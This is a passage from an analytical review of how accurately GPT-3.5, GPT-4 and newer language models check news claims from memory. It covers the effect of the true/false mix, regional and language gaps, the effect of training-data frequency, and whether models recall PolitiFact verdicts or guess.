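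### Why accuracy doesn't carry over to a different mix

When a model is much better on one side than on the other, its accuracy depends on how many claims fall on each side. If p is the share of false claims, then

accuracy = p × (accuracy on false claims) + (1 − p) × (accuracy on true claims).

GPT-3.5's PolitiFact rates are 84.5% for false claims and 42.5% for true ones, so on a set that is half false it would score 0.5 × 84.5 + 0.5 × 42.5 = 63.5%. On a set that is 80% false, it would score 0.8 × 84.5 + 0.2 × 42.5, or about 76%, which is more than 12 points higher even though the model hasn't improved. The next table applies the same formula to the other results, counting "unclear" as wrong for Global-Liar.

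| Source of the rates | 20% false | 50% false | 80% false |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolitiFact, GPT-3.5 | 51% | 64% | 76% |
| Global-Liar, GPT-3.5, March | 83% | 67% | 51% |
| PolitiFact, GPT-4 | 71% | 75% | 80% |
| Global-Liar, GPT-4, March | 89% | 82% | 74% |
| Global-Liar, GPT-4, June | 73% | 75% | 77% |
| Always answering "false" | 20% | 50% | 80% |

The two GPT-3.5 rows almost mirror each other. When 80% of the claims are false, none of the models beats a program that always answers "false", although GPT-4 with its PolitiFact rates falls less than a point short.

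Quelle and Bovet ran into this problem when they tested GPT-3.5 on fact-checks in 14 languages. From memory, it got 82% of the Turkish claims right in the original language and only 61% of the English ones. GPT-3.5 probably doesn't know more about events reported in Turkish. Quelle and Bovet point out that fact-checking organisations choose their claims differently and that the mix of verdicts differs by language, which is why they also report F1 scores. The F1 score is still higher for Turkish than for English, 82 to 69, but the gap is smaller.

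The mix of true and false claims also affects how far a user can trust a verdict. DeVerna and colleagues note that trustworthy content is far more abundant than misinformation. If 100 of 1,000 posts were false, GPT-3.5 at its PolitiFact rates would flag about 84 of the false posts and 517 of the 900 true ones, so six out of seven flags would be mistakes. At the March snapshot's rates from Global-Liar, it would flag 41 false posts and no true ones.

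Those two forecasts are for the same family of models and the same 1,000 posts. The formula corrects for a different mix of true and false claims, but only if the model's accuracy on each kind stays the same. Between these two test sets, both accuracies changed by more than 40 points. To predict how well a model will do on a new stream of claims, someone has to test it on a sample from that stream and report the results for true and false claims separately.

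### What changed between March and June

Separating the results for true and false statements also helps explain why GPT-4's accuracy on Global-Liar fell from 81.6% in March 2023 to 74.6% in June. The June version was less likely to call statements true. It labelled 42 of the true statements "unclear", up from 9 in March, but on the false statements it was more accurate and used "unclear" less often.

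Whether that made GPT-4 a worse fact-checker depends on what share of the claims are false. The June snapshot judged 34 fewer of the 150 true statements correctly than the March one did, and 13 more of the 150 false ones. At those rates, the two snapshots are equally accurate when about 72% of the claims are false, and June is more accurate when the share is higher. Mirza and colleagues' conclusion that the March version was more accurate therefore holds for their balanced set, but not for every set.

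GPT-3.5 shifted slightly in the same direction between March and June, judging five more false statements correctly and seven fewer true ones. A June variant that accepted longer prompts did almost exactly the same as the standard June version, judging 67 false and 133 true statements correctly.

The same snapshots also differed on a task unrelated to news. *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (2023) reports how well they judged whether a number was prime. The March GPT-4 and the June GPT-3.5 mostly recognised both prime and composite numbers, while the other two snapshots gave less balanced answers. Telling the models to reason step by step improved GPT-4's accuracy by 24.4% in March but made almost no difference in June. GPT-3.5 showed the reverse, with almost no improvement in March and 15.8% in June.

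OpenAI's updates probably changed how the models turn stored knowledge into answers, including which answer they default to when that knowledge doesn't settle the question. GPT-4 is unlikely to have lost the ability to test for primes in three months, or its knowledge of dozens of news stories. OpenAI hasn't published enough about the updates to confirm this explanation.

### Asking the same question again

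Chance explains very little of these differences. At temperature zero, each model's first answer scored almost the same in Mirza and colleagues' test as the majority of five. For GPT-3.5 of March the F1 score was 48.38% both ways. For GPT-4 it moved from 56.66% to 56.86% in March and from 55.29% to 54.76% in June. (These scores look low because they average over three labels, and no statement in the set deserves the label "unclear", so that label contributes a zero.)

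Asking the same question several times and taking the majority answer does help at high temperatures, where single answers become erratic. The accuracy of single answers fell markedly between temperatures of 1.5 and 2, except with the June version of GPT-4, and the majority vote recovered some of the loss.

People who use the ChatGPT website can't set the temperature, and they see the answers vary. PolitiFact's *Can ChatGPT fact-check?* reports that the answers changed with the wording and order of the questions, and that asking the same question twice sometimes produced two different ratings. Asking several times can reduce this random variation, but it won't correct a bias, because a model that tends to call unfamiliar true headlines false will mostly repeat the mistake.

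### What the direction of the errors does to readers

ChatGPT flagged nine out of ten false headlines but was unsure about most of the true ones. DeVerna and colleagues ran a randomised experiment with 2,159 Americans to test whether its answers help people judge headlines and decide what to share. They used the same 40 headlines, half favouring Democrats and half favouring Republicans. One group of participants said whether they believed each headline, and another said whether they would share it on social media.

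Within each group, some participants saw only the headlines. Others saw ChatGPT's answer under every headline, could choose whether to see it, or saw a human-written fact-check. The researchers measured discernment, the percentage of true headlines that people believed (or would share) minus the percentage of false ones.

| Condition, compared with headlines only | Discernment in belief | Discernment in sharing |
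|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's answer always shown | −4.5 points | −0.4 points |
| ChatGPT's answer optional | −0.3 points | −0.7 points |
| Human fact-check always shown | +18.1 points | +9.0 points |

Both human effects are statistically significant, but none of the four ChatGPT effects is. ChatGPT's answers didn't help people on average, even though it labelled 18 of the 20 false headlines correctly and mislabelled none.

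The human fact-checks worked mainly by increasing belief in the true headlines, by almost 16 points, and barely changed belief in the false ones. With headlines like these, then, readers had little to gain from debunking and much more from confirmation of what was true. ChatGPT was better at identifying the false headlines, and confirmed only three of the 20 true ones.

When ChatGPT called a true headline false, people's belief in it fell by 12.75 points. When ChatGPT was unsure about a false headline, belief in it rose by about 9 points and willingness to share it by almost 10. The one clear benefit was that people were 11 points more willing to share true headlines that ChatGPT had confirmed.

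The finding about uncertainty is the weakest of these, because ChatGPT was unsure about only two false headlines. One said that a Trump voter wanted Taco Bell shut down for being "too Mexican", and ChatGPT replied that someone with racist views might well want that. Readers may have taken such an answer as mild support for the headline, which a plain "I don't know" might not have given.

The comparison with human fact-checks is also uneven. Those fact-checks were always right, opened with a clear verdict and told readers whether the publisher was trustworthy. The researchers collected the data on them a year after the rest, at reviewers' request. The experiment therefore can't establish whether people trust humans more than ChatGPT. It does show that fact-checks on these headlines can help readers, and that ChatGPT's answers didn't.

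Participants who could choose whether to see ChatGPT's answer opened it for slightly more than half of the headlines on average. They were 29 points more likely to believe a false headline when they had opened the answer than when they hadn't, even if the answer correctly called it false. The answers may not have caused this difference, because participants may have chosen to open them mostly for headlines they already found believable.

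In an experiment with 80 crowdworkers, Si, Goyal and colleagues (*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*) similarly found that explanations from language models helped people check claims, except when the explanations were convincingly wrong.

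## Does accuracy depend on how much was written about an event?

Language models answer simple factual questions much more reliably when their training text mentions the fact often. Researchers have established this by counting the relevant training documents and, in one experiment, by deleting some of them and retraining a model. The evidence that the same is true of checking claims is weaker. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse on news from Africa than on news from North America, and GPT-3.5 did worse on claims in Telugu than on the same claims in English, but a shortage of text about the events is only one possible cause.

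### Why repetition should help

A single mention of a fact changes the model's parameters only slightly, and later passages on other subjects may partly undo the change. Thousands of mentions push the parameters in roughly the same direction.

Training documents that word a fact in different ways should help too, because people rarely phrase a claim the way a single document did. A model may store the fact that Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club and still fail to answer which famous band played its first gig there. Researchers call this the reversal curse. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5 recalled 83% of the facts it had stored when the question followed the order of the original Wikipedia text, and 74% when the question reversed that order.

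This is only indirect evidence that varied wording helps. A direct test would change the wording of the training text while keeping the number of mentions the same. *LMEnt* (2025), which presents tools for tracing a model's knowledge back to its training data, found that how often a fact appeared didn't fully explain when models learned or forgot it. Other possible factors are when the fact first appears in training and the different ways the text names a person or thing.

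### Counting the documents

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) worked mainly with BLOOM and GPT-Neo, two families of models with public training data. They counted the training documents that mention both the subject of a trivia question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for "In what city was the poet Dante born?" To do this, they used software to identify the people, places and things in 2.1 terabytes of text.

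The largest BLOOM model, with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when around ten documents mentioned both names, and more than 55% when around 10,000 did. Each tenfold increase in documents therefore added roughly ten percentage points on average.

The counts are rough. Kandpal and colleagues read one counted document for each of 300 questions, and 33% of these documents contained the full answer while another 27% contained something relevant. But it did matter that both names appeared together. When fewer than five documents mentioned both, the number that mentioned only one no longer predicted accuracy.

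The questions about rare facts weren't unusually confusing in themselves. The researchers looked at how well people answered the same kind of questions with the background text in front of them, and people did best on the rarest facts.

In a stronger test, Kandpal and colleagues trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters twice. Before the second run, they picked 100 questions from each frequency band and deleted every document relevant to them, about 30% of the training text. The second model did much worse on questions that originally had many relevant documents. The two models differed little on questions that had few, because both did poorly on those. The second model also trained for 30% fewer steps, which may account for some of the drop in accuracy, but this is still the best evidence that the documents themselves cause the difference.

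In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in 12 languages. They tested OLMo-7B, another model with open training data, on 1,197 facts. The probability of a correct answer rose almost linearly with the logarithm of the number of relevant documents (correlation 0.93).

Frequency is much less useful for predicting whether a model will get a single fact right. Liu and colleagues tried to predict whether each answer would be correct from whether the fact's document count passed a threshold, which they chose separately for each language. The predictions were right 60% to 84% of the time. In English they were right 82% of the time, but OLMo answered about 80% of the English questions correctly, so always predicting a correct answer would have worked almost as well.

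### Page views as a substitute

Nobody outside OpenAI can count the documents in its training data. In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) instead used monthly Wikipedia page views as a rough measure of how much the web discusses a subject. They used Wikidata, a public database, to generate about 14,000 questions covering 16 kinds of fact, such as a person's occupation or a film's director.

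The researchers tested ten models, including davinci-003, a late version of GPT-3. It answered about 35% of all the questions correctly, but only 19% of the 4,000 about the least popular subjects. Larger models outperformed smaller ones mostly on questions about popular subjects. On the 4,000 about the least popular subjects, a GPT-Neo model with 6 billion parameters scored 15% and one with 20 billion scored 16%.

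Some correct answers about obscure subjects were probably guesses. The models did well on questions about countries regardless of how popular the subject was, and Mallen and colleagues suspect that the models could often guess the answer from the subject's name. Guessing is even easier in claim-checking, where the answer may only have to be "true" or "false".

Kandpal and colleagues were more optimistic about size. They found that larger models did learn more rare facts, but that the gains came very slowly as size increased. Extending the trend for BLOOM, they estimated that it would need more than 10<sup>18</sup> parameters, over five million times as many as the largest BLOOM model, to match people on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents. Their introduction gives a figure a thousand times smaller, so the estimate is best taken to mean only that such a model would be far too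 large to build.

### Rare facts in newer models

Models released since then store far more rare facts than these results suggest, but still have trouble recalling them. Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and separated the facts a model had stored from those it could recall when asked.

To test whether the model had stored a fact, the researchers showed it the passage containing the fact, cut off just before the answer, and asked it to continue the text or answer a question. To test whether it could recall the fact, they asked four questions without the passage, two in the original order and two reversed. They counted the fact as recalled only if the model got all four right in most of its attempts.

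GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but failed to recall about 26% to 34% without reasoning first. The table compares Gemini 3 Pro's results on facts from the least-viewed and most-viewed fifths of Wikipedia pages. The last row adds the reported gains from reasoning to the figures in the row above.

| Gemini 3 Pro | Least-viewed pages | Most-viewed pages |
|---|---|---|
| Facts stored | 94.5% | 99.5% |
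| Stored facts recalled directly | 63.3% | 84.6% |
| Stored facts recalled after reasoning | 83.4% | 95.9% |

The gap between popular and rare facts is only 5 points for storage but 21 points for direct recall. Recall was the stricter test, since a fact counted as stored if one of two prompts succeeded. Even the rare facts all appear in Wikipedia articles, unlike many local rumours and minor political events.

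Checking a claim may be easier than answering a question, because a true claim already contains the answer. When Calderon and colleagues offered multiple-choice answers, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones, so the models could recognise answers they had trouble producing. A model might likewise recognise the claim that Oasis first played at the Boardwalk. If the claim falsely named another band, the model would still have to recall Oasis to refute it. The experiment didn't include true-or-false claims, so this remains a guess.

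### News from six regions

Global-Liar, the test set of true newspaper statements and false statements debunked by AFP, is the best available evidence on whether frequency matters for claims about news. Mirza and colleagues report these accuracies for 50 statements per region from before the training cutoff, with "unclear" counted as wrong:

| Region | GPT-3.5, March | GPT-3.5, June | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June |
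|---|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 84% | 76% | 96% | 88% |
| Europe | 72% | 64% | 86% | 78% |
| Asia-Pacific | 70% | 76% | 82% | 82% |
| Latin America | 57% | 62% | 86% | 76% |
| Middle East | 57% | 62% | 76% | 76% |
| Africa | 62% | 60% | 64% | 48% |

Mirza and colleagues call the top three regions the Global North and the bottom three the Global South, but note that Asia-Pacific includes countries from both. The averages are 79.3% for the Global North and 65.3% for the Global South.

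GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5 varied by region. Between the two March snapshots, accuracy rose by 29 points for Latin America but by only 2 points for Africa, a difference of one statement. The African result resembles Mallen and colleagues' finding that a larger model barely helped with unpopular subjects. The Latin American result doesn't fit that pattern, unless GPT-4's training text covered the region much better.

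With 50 statements per region, a score of 64% has a margin of error of about 13 points either way. The 32-point gap between North America and Africa for GPT-4 in March is too large to be due to chance, but many of the smaller differences could be.

The published significance tests overstate the certainty of the regional differences. They treat 15,000 answers as independent, but the answers came from only 600 statements (including those from after the cutoff), each submitted five times to each of five model versions. The estimated disadvantage of the Global South is 13 standard errors from zero. If all 25 answers to a statement always agreed, the standard error should be five times as large, which would put the estimate 2.6 standard errors from zero. Even in this worst case, the difference between North and South would remain significant, but no individual region would differ significantly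 from Asia-Pacific, the baseline region.

#### Less text or harder claims?

The North–South difference still doesn't show that the models' training data contained too little about the South. At least four of the nine false statements that every model version marked as true concern Africa. One said that the Zimbabwean businessman Genius Kadungure, who died in a car crash, had bought his own coffin a week earlier. The models may have got this wrong because their training data contained little about him, or because the story is believable. If more of AFP's North American claims were famous or absurd, the models would do better on them even without more training data about the continent.

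Counting the documents about each event would help test whether accuracy depends on coverage. OpenAI's training data isn't available, but counts from public text would be a reasonable substitute. Kandpal and colleagues compared five public text collections and found that facts common in one tend to be common in the others, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97. Another option is to test the same claims on an open model such as OLMo, whose training data is public. Mirza and colleagues did neither, so their explanation that training data underrepresents the Global South is plausible but untested.

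*Understanding Inequality of LLM Fact-Checking over Geographic Regions* reports large regional gaps in models newer than those from 2023. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 all showed them when they had no direct access to the answer. Access to Wikipedia didn't close the gaps and often made accuracy worse. With it, Llama's accuracy fell most on African claims, which were already its weakest. Wikipedia may have little about the events behind those claims, though the researchers also blame the difficulty of searching it and interpreting the results.

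#### COVID-19 and government

Differences between topics are just as hard to interpret. Mirza and colleagues report that in an early PolitiFact test by Emma Hoes and her colleagues, ChatGPT was most accurate on claims about COVID-19 (82.1%) and much less accurate on claims about government (63.8%). People wrote a great deal about COVID-19, which could explain the gap.

A different mix of true and false claims could explain the gap equally well. If GPT-3.5 judged true claims and false claims each as accurately as it did in Quelle and Bovet's PolitiFact test, it would score 82.1% on a topic where 94% of the claims are false and 63.8% on one where 51% are. A topic full of viral hoaxes could have close to 94% false claims. The two scores alone don't show whether the gap comes from this mix or from better knowledge of COVID-19.

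### The same claims in another language

Translation offers a way to separate what a model has stored from what it can use, because translating a claim doesn't add any information about the event. Quelle and Bovet gave GPT-3.5 fact-checked claims in 13 languages other than English, then gave it the same claims after Google Translate had turned them into English. These are the F1 scores without web search:

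| Language | Claims | Original | English translation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telugu | 500 | 27.2 | 67.0 | +39.8 |
| Farsi | 259 | 36.3 | 72.0 | +35.7 |
| Azerbaijani | 98 | 15.6 | 42.3 | +26.6 |
| Chinese | 174 | 42.9 | 68.6 | +25.7 |
| Tamil | 500 | 51.6 | 67.7 | +16.1 |
| Hebrew | 287 | 40.7 | 56.5 | +15.9 |
| Portuguese | 500 | 64.3 | 77.0 | +12.7 |
| Spanish | 500 | 49.5 | 57.7 | +8.2 |
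| Indonesian | 500 | 79.6 | 87.5 | +7.9 |
| French | 166 | 72.3 | 75.6 | +3.3 |
| Turkish | 500 | 81.9 | 83.6 | +1.7 |
| Italian | 427 | 47.1 | 48.3 | +1.2 |
| Thai | 69 | 66.5 | 50.4 | −16.0 |

The average rose from 52 to 66. After translation, GPT-3.5 did almost as well on the Telugu claims as on claims originally in English, where its F1 score was 68.7. A lack of text about the events can't be the main reason for its low score in Telugu, because the same model gave much better verdicts once the claims were in English.

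GPT-3.5 was 27% accurate on the original Telugu claims, perhaps partly because it didn't understand them. If a verdict only had to be on the correct side, that is far worse than tossing a coin, which suggests that the model often gave unusable answers or misread the claims. The improvement doesn't have to come from remembered facts, because a model that understands a claim can also better guess whether it sounds plausible.

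The remaining differences between languages are harder to explain. GPT-3.5 scored only 42.3 on the Azerbaijani claims even in English, which could mean that it knew little about the events. But there were only 98 of these claims, and each language had a different set of claims, so Quelle and Bovet put most weight on comparing each original with its translation.

Languages that don't use the Latin alphabet mostly gained more from translation. Five of the six gained at least 15 points, while only one of the seven that use it, Azerbaijani, gained more than 13. In a related pattern, Liu and colleagues found that with longer training, OLMo's recall kept improving in languages with the Latin alphabet, including Turkish, which isn't related to English, but levelled off early in Arabic, Greek, Japanese and Korean. A shared alphabet probably helps a model connect a name in one language with facts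 it learned about that name in another.

OLMo correctly answered 248 of the 1,197 questions in Ukrainian even though the facts fell below the frequency threshold for that language. Liu and colleagues attribute these correct answers mainly to English text about the same facts, but they found that this transfer from English was mostly confined to certain kinds of fact involving names. English text about an event in Ukraine therefore won't always help a model answer a question about it in Ukrainian.

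#### English, Russian and Ukrainian

*In Generative AI we Trust* compares ChatGPT with Bing Chat, which could also search the web, on 25 political statements in three languages. The researchers gave each statement once without a source and four times with different sources, such as Russian officials or American social media users, for a total of 125 prompts per language. These are the shares that each chatbot correctly identified as true, false or borderline:

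| Chatbot | English | Russian | Ukrainian |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 79% | 70% | 68% |
| Bing Chat | 66% | 70% | 66% |

ChatGPT's 11-point drop from English to Ukrainian can't come from harder claims, because the statements were the same in all three languages. But with only 25 different statements, the drop could easily be chance. In the researchers' statistical analysis of both chatbots, language had no significant effect on the rate of wrong answers.

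Both chatbots answered nearly every English prompt, but Bing Chat gave no usable answer to 14% of the Russian prompts and 10% of the Ukrainian ones. The chatbots were also more likely to avoid answering prompts about the Holocaust and Russia's war against Ukraine, possibly because of restrictions their developers had added.

Saju and colleagues found a similar effect in a much larger test of five models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, on 61,523 claims. The share of claims on which the models gave no verdict varied by language. A model can therefore have lower accuracy in a language because it answers less often, even if the verdicts it gives are just as good.

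### Votes in Congress and OECD statistics

Individual votes and official statistics seem like good examples of facts that few people write about. For *Task-Oriented Automatic Fact-Checking with Frame-Semantics* (2025), Devasier, Mediratta and colleagues built one database of almost 7.2 million votes by members of the US Congress and another of 434 tables from the OECD, an international organisation that publishes economic and social statistics. They then selected 79 PolitiFact claims about votes and 68 about OECD statistics, all with fact-checks that cited these kinds of records.

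Working from memory, GPT-4o matched PolitiFact's label for 4.4% of the voting claims and 7.3% of the OECD claims. Devasier and colleagues conclude that the model's internal knowledge isn't enough to verify such claims.

Accuracy may depend on how much was written about an event, but these scores are too low to be good evidence for it. The researchers merged Pants on Fire with False, which left five labels, so picking one at random would be right about 20% of the time. Lack of knowledge alone shouldn't put a model's score so far below that. GPT-4o probably often gave no label, or gave answers that the scoring didn't accept.

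The paper doesn't include the prompt for this memory-only test. The prompt for checking OECD claims against retrieved data includes an instruction not to use outside knowledge, and the one for voting claims has "Irrelevant" as a possible label. If the memory-only prompt had similar wording, it probably made GPT-4o less likely to give a verdict without data.

Some of the claims are also well known. One is that the United States is the only industrialised country without universal healthcare, and another is that Marco Rubio voted against the Violence Against Women Act. PolitiFact chooses claims that people are likely to repeat, so both subjects probably appeared many times in GPT-4o's training data, even if a single vote or a cell in an OECD table may be obscure.

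Even with the databases, the full system matched PolitiFact's label for only 7.6% of the voting claims and 21.4% of the OECD claims. Excluding claims for which it found no relevant evidence raises those figures to 20.7% and 42.9%, but they then cover a different set of claims, so they aren't directly comparable with GPT-4o's scores from memory. Much of the difficulty was in finding the right bill. The best search method placed only 16.5% of the relevant bills among its top ten results, and at most 56.8% of them were in the database.

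## Do the models know the facts, remember the published verdict, or guess?

When GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 checked PolitiFact claims from memory, they probably knew some of the facts, remembered some of the published verdicts, and sometimes guessed. They matched PolitiFact's exact labels too rarely to have memorised most of its verdicts, but they may well have remembered some. Guessing could also explain a good part of their scores, because simple programs that use only a claim's wording can match GPT-3.5's accuracy on PolitiFact's six labels. Tests from 2025 and 2026 distinguish memory from guessing fairly well, but they are less good at distinguishing remembered facts from a remembered verdict.

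### One claim, three ways to get it right

For example, a viral image from February 2020 claimed that President Trump's limousine driver did burnouts at the Daytona 500. PolitiFact rated the claim Pants on Fire.

A model could get this right by recalling the facts. The news reports that Quelle and Bovet retrieved for this claim describe Trump's limousine taking a lap of the track on 16 February, and the race finishing the next day without him. They don't mention any burnouts by the limousine, so to answer "false", a model would have to infer that reporters would have mentioned such a stunt. A model that remembered the weekend only roughly could easily accept the claim, since the limousine was on the track.

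The model could also recall PolitiFact's fact-check, which explains that someone had altered the picture and calls the rating "extra-smoky". If the model had stored that article, it could give the exact label.

The model could instead guess, either from the source name "Viral image" or because a presidential driver is unlikely to perform stunts in an armoured car. Guessing takes general knowledge but no memory of February 2020.

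Knowing the facts and remembering the verdict overlap in practice, because PolitiFact's article contains both. A model might remember from the article that the picture was altered but forget the rating.

### Were PolitiFact's verdicts in the training text?

PolitiFact's verdicts were probably in the models' training data, though nobody outside OpenAI can check. PolitiFact has published its fact-checks on the open web since 2007, and Quelle and Bovet note that the GPT models' training data includes a filtered version of Common Crawl, an archive of web pages that goes back to 2008. The verdicts are also easy to copy. DeVerna and colleagues collected 25,224 claims by crawling PolitiFact's public list. Wang (2017), in *Liar, Liar Pants on Fire*, released LIAR, a downloadable collection of 12,836 statements and their labels, four years before the models' cutoff.

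Quelle and Bovet worry that a model may judge a claim correctly only because it remembers the published fact-check, and so may do badly on claims nobody has checked yet. But they point out that falsehoods recur across platforms and languages, so remembering old verdicts could help.

PolitiFact's archive supports them. Some of its articles link a claim to an earlier check, and *That is a Known Lie*, a 2020 paper, used these links to test whether programs could find the matching check among 16,636. *Towards Reliable Misinformation Mitigation* (Pelrine, Imouza and colleagues, 2023) found near-duplicates in LIAR, such as "We've doubled the production of clean energy" and "We've doubled our use of renewable energy".

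Remembering old verdicts is useful, and a human fact-checker would look for earlier work too. However, if much of GPT-4's 75% came from stored verdicts, that score is a poor guide to how it would handle a new rumour. An old verdict can also mislead if it was about a slightly different claim. For example, a country might double its production of clean energy without doubling its use of renewable energy.

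### What the six-way scores imply

A model that remembered PolitiFact's verdicts well should reproduce the exact labels. In Quelle and Bovet's test, GPT-3.5 did so for only 24.7% of the claims and GPT-4 for 36.7%.

The labels don't limit accuracy much, at least for newer models. When DeVerna and colleagues gave models summaries of PolitiFact's articles that included the verdicts, GPT-4o reached a macro F1 of 0.90 on the six-label task. Without the summaries, the standard models they tested scored only about 0.1 to 0.3.

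A simple calculation gives a rough limit on how many labels GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could have recalled. Suppose a model recalls the label for a share r of the claims and picks one of the six labels at random for the rest. On Quelle and Bovet's balanced sample, its score would be

six-way accuracy = r + (1 − r)/6.

To match the actual scores, r would have to be about 10% for GPT-3.5 and 24% for GPT-4. The true shares are probably lower, because knowledge and good guesses also produce some exact matches.

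The same model would have a two-way accuracy of r + (1 − r)/2, which is 55% for GPT-3.5 and 62% for GPT-4. They actually scored 63.5% and 75.2%. Recall of exact labels could therefore explain at most about a third of GPT-3.5's advantage over a coin toss and half of GPT-4's.

This is good evidence against wholesale recall, but it doesn't rule out partial recall. A model may remember that fact-checkers debunked a claim without remembering whether the label was False or Pants on Fire. That would raise its two-way score much more than its six-way score, and the calculation above wouldn't detect partial recall of this kind.

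A low score also doesn't prove that the verdicts were missing from the training text. *DCR* (2025) reports an experiment in which researchers deliberately exposed open models to the test data of LIAR2, a newer collection with six labels. The best models still got only about 45% to 50% right.

### How far the wording alone can go

Wang's 2017 LIAR paper gives an idea of what guessing can achieve. Wang trained several classifiers, programs that learn to sort items into categories, on about 10,000 labelled PolitiFact statements. The classifiers then had to choose among the six labels for 1,283 new statements without looking anything up. The best classifier that used only the text was a convolutional neural network, which learns short patterns of words.

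| Method | Six-way accuracy |
|---|---|
| Always choosing the most common label | 20.8% |
| Logistic regression | 24.7% |
| Support vector machine | 25.5% |
| Convolutional network, text only | 27.0% |
| Convolutional network, text and speaker | 24.8% |
| Convolutional network, text and all background details | 27.4% |

GPT-3.5 scored 24.7% on Quelle and Bovet's sample, and GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 26.6% in an earlier test on LIAR claims. Both scores are in the same range as those of Wang's programs, even though GPT-3.5 was trained on far more text about politics.

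The comparison isn't fair, because the data and the training both differ. Quelle and Bovet's claims run to 2022, are equally divided among the labels and came with a speaker and date. LIAR's are mostly from 2007 to 2016 and include only about half as many Pants on Fire claims as claims with each other label. Wang's classifiers also trained on thousands of PolitiFact's decisions, and so learned how often it uses each label, whereas GPT-3.5 had only its general training and a prompt. Matching scores therefore don't prove that GPT-3.5 was guessing, but they do mean that a six-way score of about 25% is no evidence of factual knowledge.

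Even Wang's classifiers used more than style. The convolutional network started with word associations learned from Google News. In each pair of near-duplicates that Pelrine and colleagues found, one statement was in LIAR's training set and the other was in its test set, so a classifier could sometimes reuse the verdict on an almost identical claim.

GPT-4 didn't clearly beat trained classifiers on LIAR either. Pelrine and colleagues asked it for a truthfulness score from 0 to 100, without telling it who made each claim, and divided the scores into six bands. GPT-4 got 28.1% right, while DeBERTa, a much smaller language model they trained on LIAR's labels, got 29.9%. The best earlier result they list is 29.4%, although *Towards Knowledge-Grounded Natural Language Understanding and Generation* (2024) cites one of 34.5%.

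#### Does the speaker's name help?

Adding the speaker's name lowered the accuracy of Wang's network from 27.0% to 24.8% on the test set but raised it from 26.0% to 27.7% on the separate set used for tuning, so it is unclear whether the name helped.

A speaker's record may be more useful. Pelrine and colleagues report that earlier research got significantly better results by adding counts of the labels PolitiFact had given each speaker. They left this information out of their own tests because PolitiFact doesn't choose statements at random. A politician known for a few falsehoods may also make many accurate statements that nobody checks. A language model could pick up the same distorted impression from news coverage.

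#### Claims that nobody could check as worded

Some claims leave out so much that knowledge can't settle them. "The senator said the earth is flat" is uncheckable unless the reader knows which senator. Pelrine and colleagues had three people sort 1,957 recent PolitiFact claims by whether the text gave enough context. They then tested GPT-4 and RoBERTa-large, a smaller model trained on LIAR. These are the macro F1 scores for a true-or-false verdict:

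| Context in the claim | Claims | GPT-4 | RoBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough to check it | 927 | 73.7 | 57.3 |
| Important details missing | 581 | 68.8 | 60.9 |
| Impossible to check | 449 | 58.5 | 71.5 |

GPT-4 did best on claims that could be checked, and RoBERTa on claims that couldn't. Pelrine and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 often relied on knowledge that carries over to new claims, while RoBERTa may have relied on patterns specific to PolitiFact's data. Nearly all the claims date from after GPT-4's main training cutoff, so remembered verdicts can't explain much of its performance. Any difference in the mix of true and false claims across the three groups is unlikely to explain why the two models showed opposite trends.

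GPT-4 still guessed to some extent. It scored a macro F1 of 58.5 on the uncheckable claims, while answering without regard to the claim would give an expected score of at most about 50 on two labels. Pelrine and colleagues read its explanations for correct answers on these claims and found that it had relied on general information, assumed that the claim was about the United States, or been lucky.

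Eight experts assessed claims from 29 collections, including LIAR, for *A Guide to Misinformation Detection Data and Evaluation* (Thibault, Curtis and colleagues, 2024). They judged that at least half of the claims couldn't be validly assessed without looking for evidence. On a memory-only test with such data, the model that is best at finding shortcuts may score highest.

The shortcuts in LIAR must be fairly subtle, though. When Thibault and colleagues trained a classifier on only the 40 most frequent words in each collection of claims, it did suspiciously well on six collections, but not on LIAR. In one of the six, nearly every tweet that mentioned a politician other than Trump had the label "false".

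### Tests that separate the three

Researchers can change a claim in ways that should affect recall and guessing differently. The table shows the results to expect from a model that relies only on recall or only on guessing.

| Test | Recalls the facts | Recalls the verdict | Guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reword the claim | Same answer | May change if the memory depends on the wording | May change with the tone |
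| Remove or swap the speaker | Same answer, unless the claim is about the speaker | Usually the same answer | May change |
| Negate the claim | Opposite answer | Opposite answer only if the model works out what the verdict implies | Often the same answer |
| Ask for PolitiFact's label | Usually the right side | Exact label | A common or plausible label |
| Use a new claim about a well-known event | Accuracy holds up | No verdict to recall | Depends on how plausible the claim sounds |

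#### Hiding the names

In the most direct recent test, *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*, Lu and Setiawan (2026) asked Qwen3-14B, an open model, to judge 2,554 real claims from memory. They then replaced the names of people, places and other specific items with placeholders and asked again.

Accuracy fell only slightly, from 71.0% to 67.8%, but the share of true claims that the model accepted fell from 42% to 13%, while the share of false claims it rejected rose from 85% to 94%. Because two thirds of the claims were false, the gain on false claims offset most of the loss on true ones. For the true claim that Russia had developed a vaccine against COVID-19, the model's verdict changed from certainly true to certainly false when Lu and Setiawan hid the names.

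Some of this drop could occur because a claim without names is harder to check. Lu and Setiawan therefore repeated the test with GPT-2-XL, an old model whose training text predates 97.5% of the claims. After masking, the share of true claims it accepted rose from 39% to 69%. Another recent model, phi-4, behaved like Qwen, and its share fell from 28% to 4%. Lu and Setiawan conclude that Qwen's drop came mostly from losing access to memorised outcomes.

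GPT-2-XL isn't an ideal comparison, because it was less accurate than always answering "false" even with the names in place. A stronger model with no memory of the events might have reacted differently. The test also doesn't show whether Qwen's answer came from a remembered fact-check or from general knowledge that Russia had a vaccine, and only the fact-check would count as leakage.

Qwen rejected almost all of the false claims even without names, so its correct "false" verdicts are weak evidence that it knew anything about the events. If GPT-3.5 behaved similarly, its high accuracy on PolitiFact's false claims would be less impressive than it looks.

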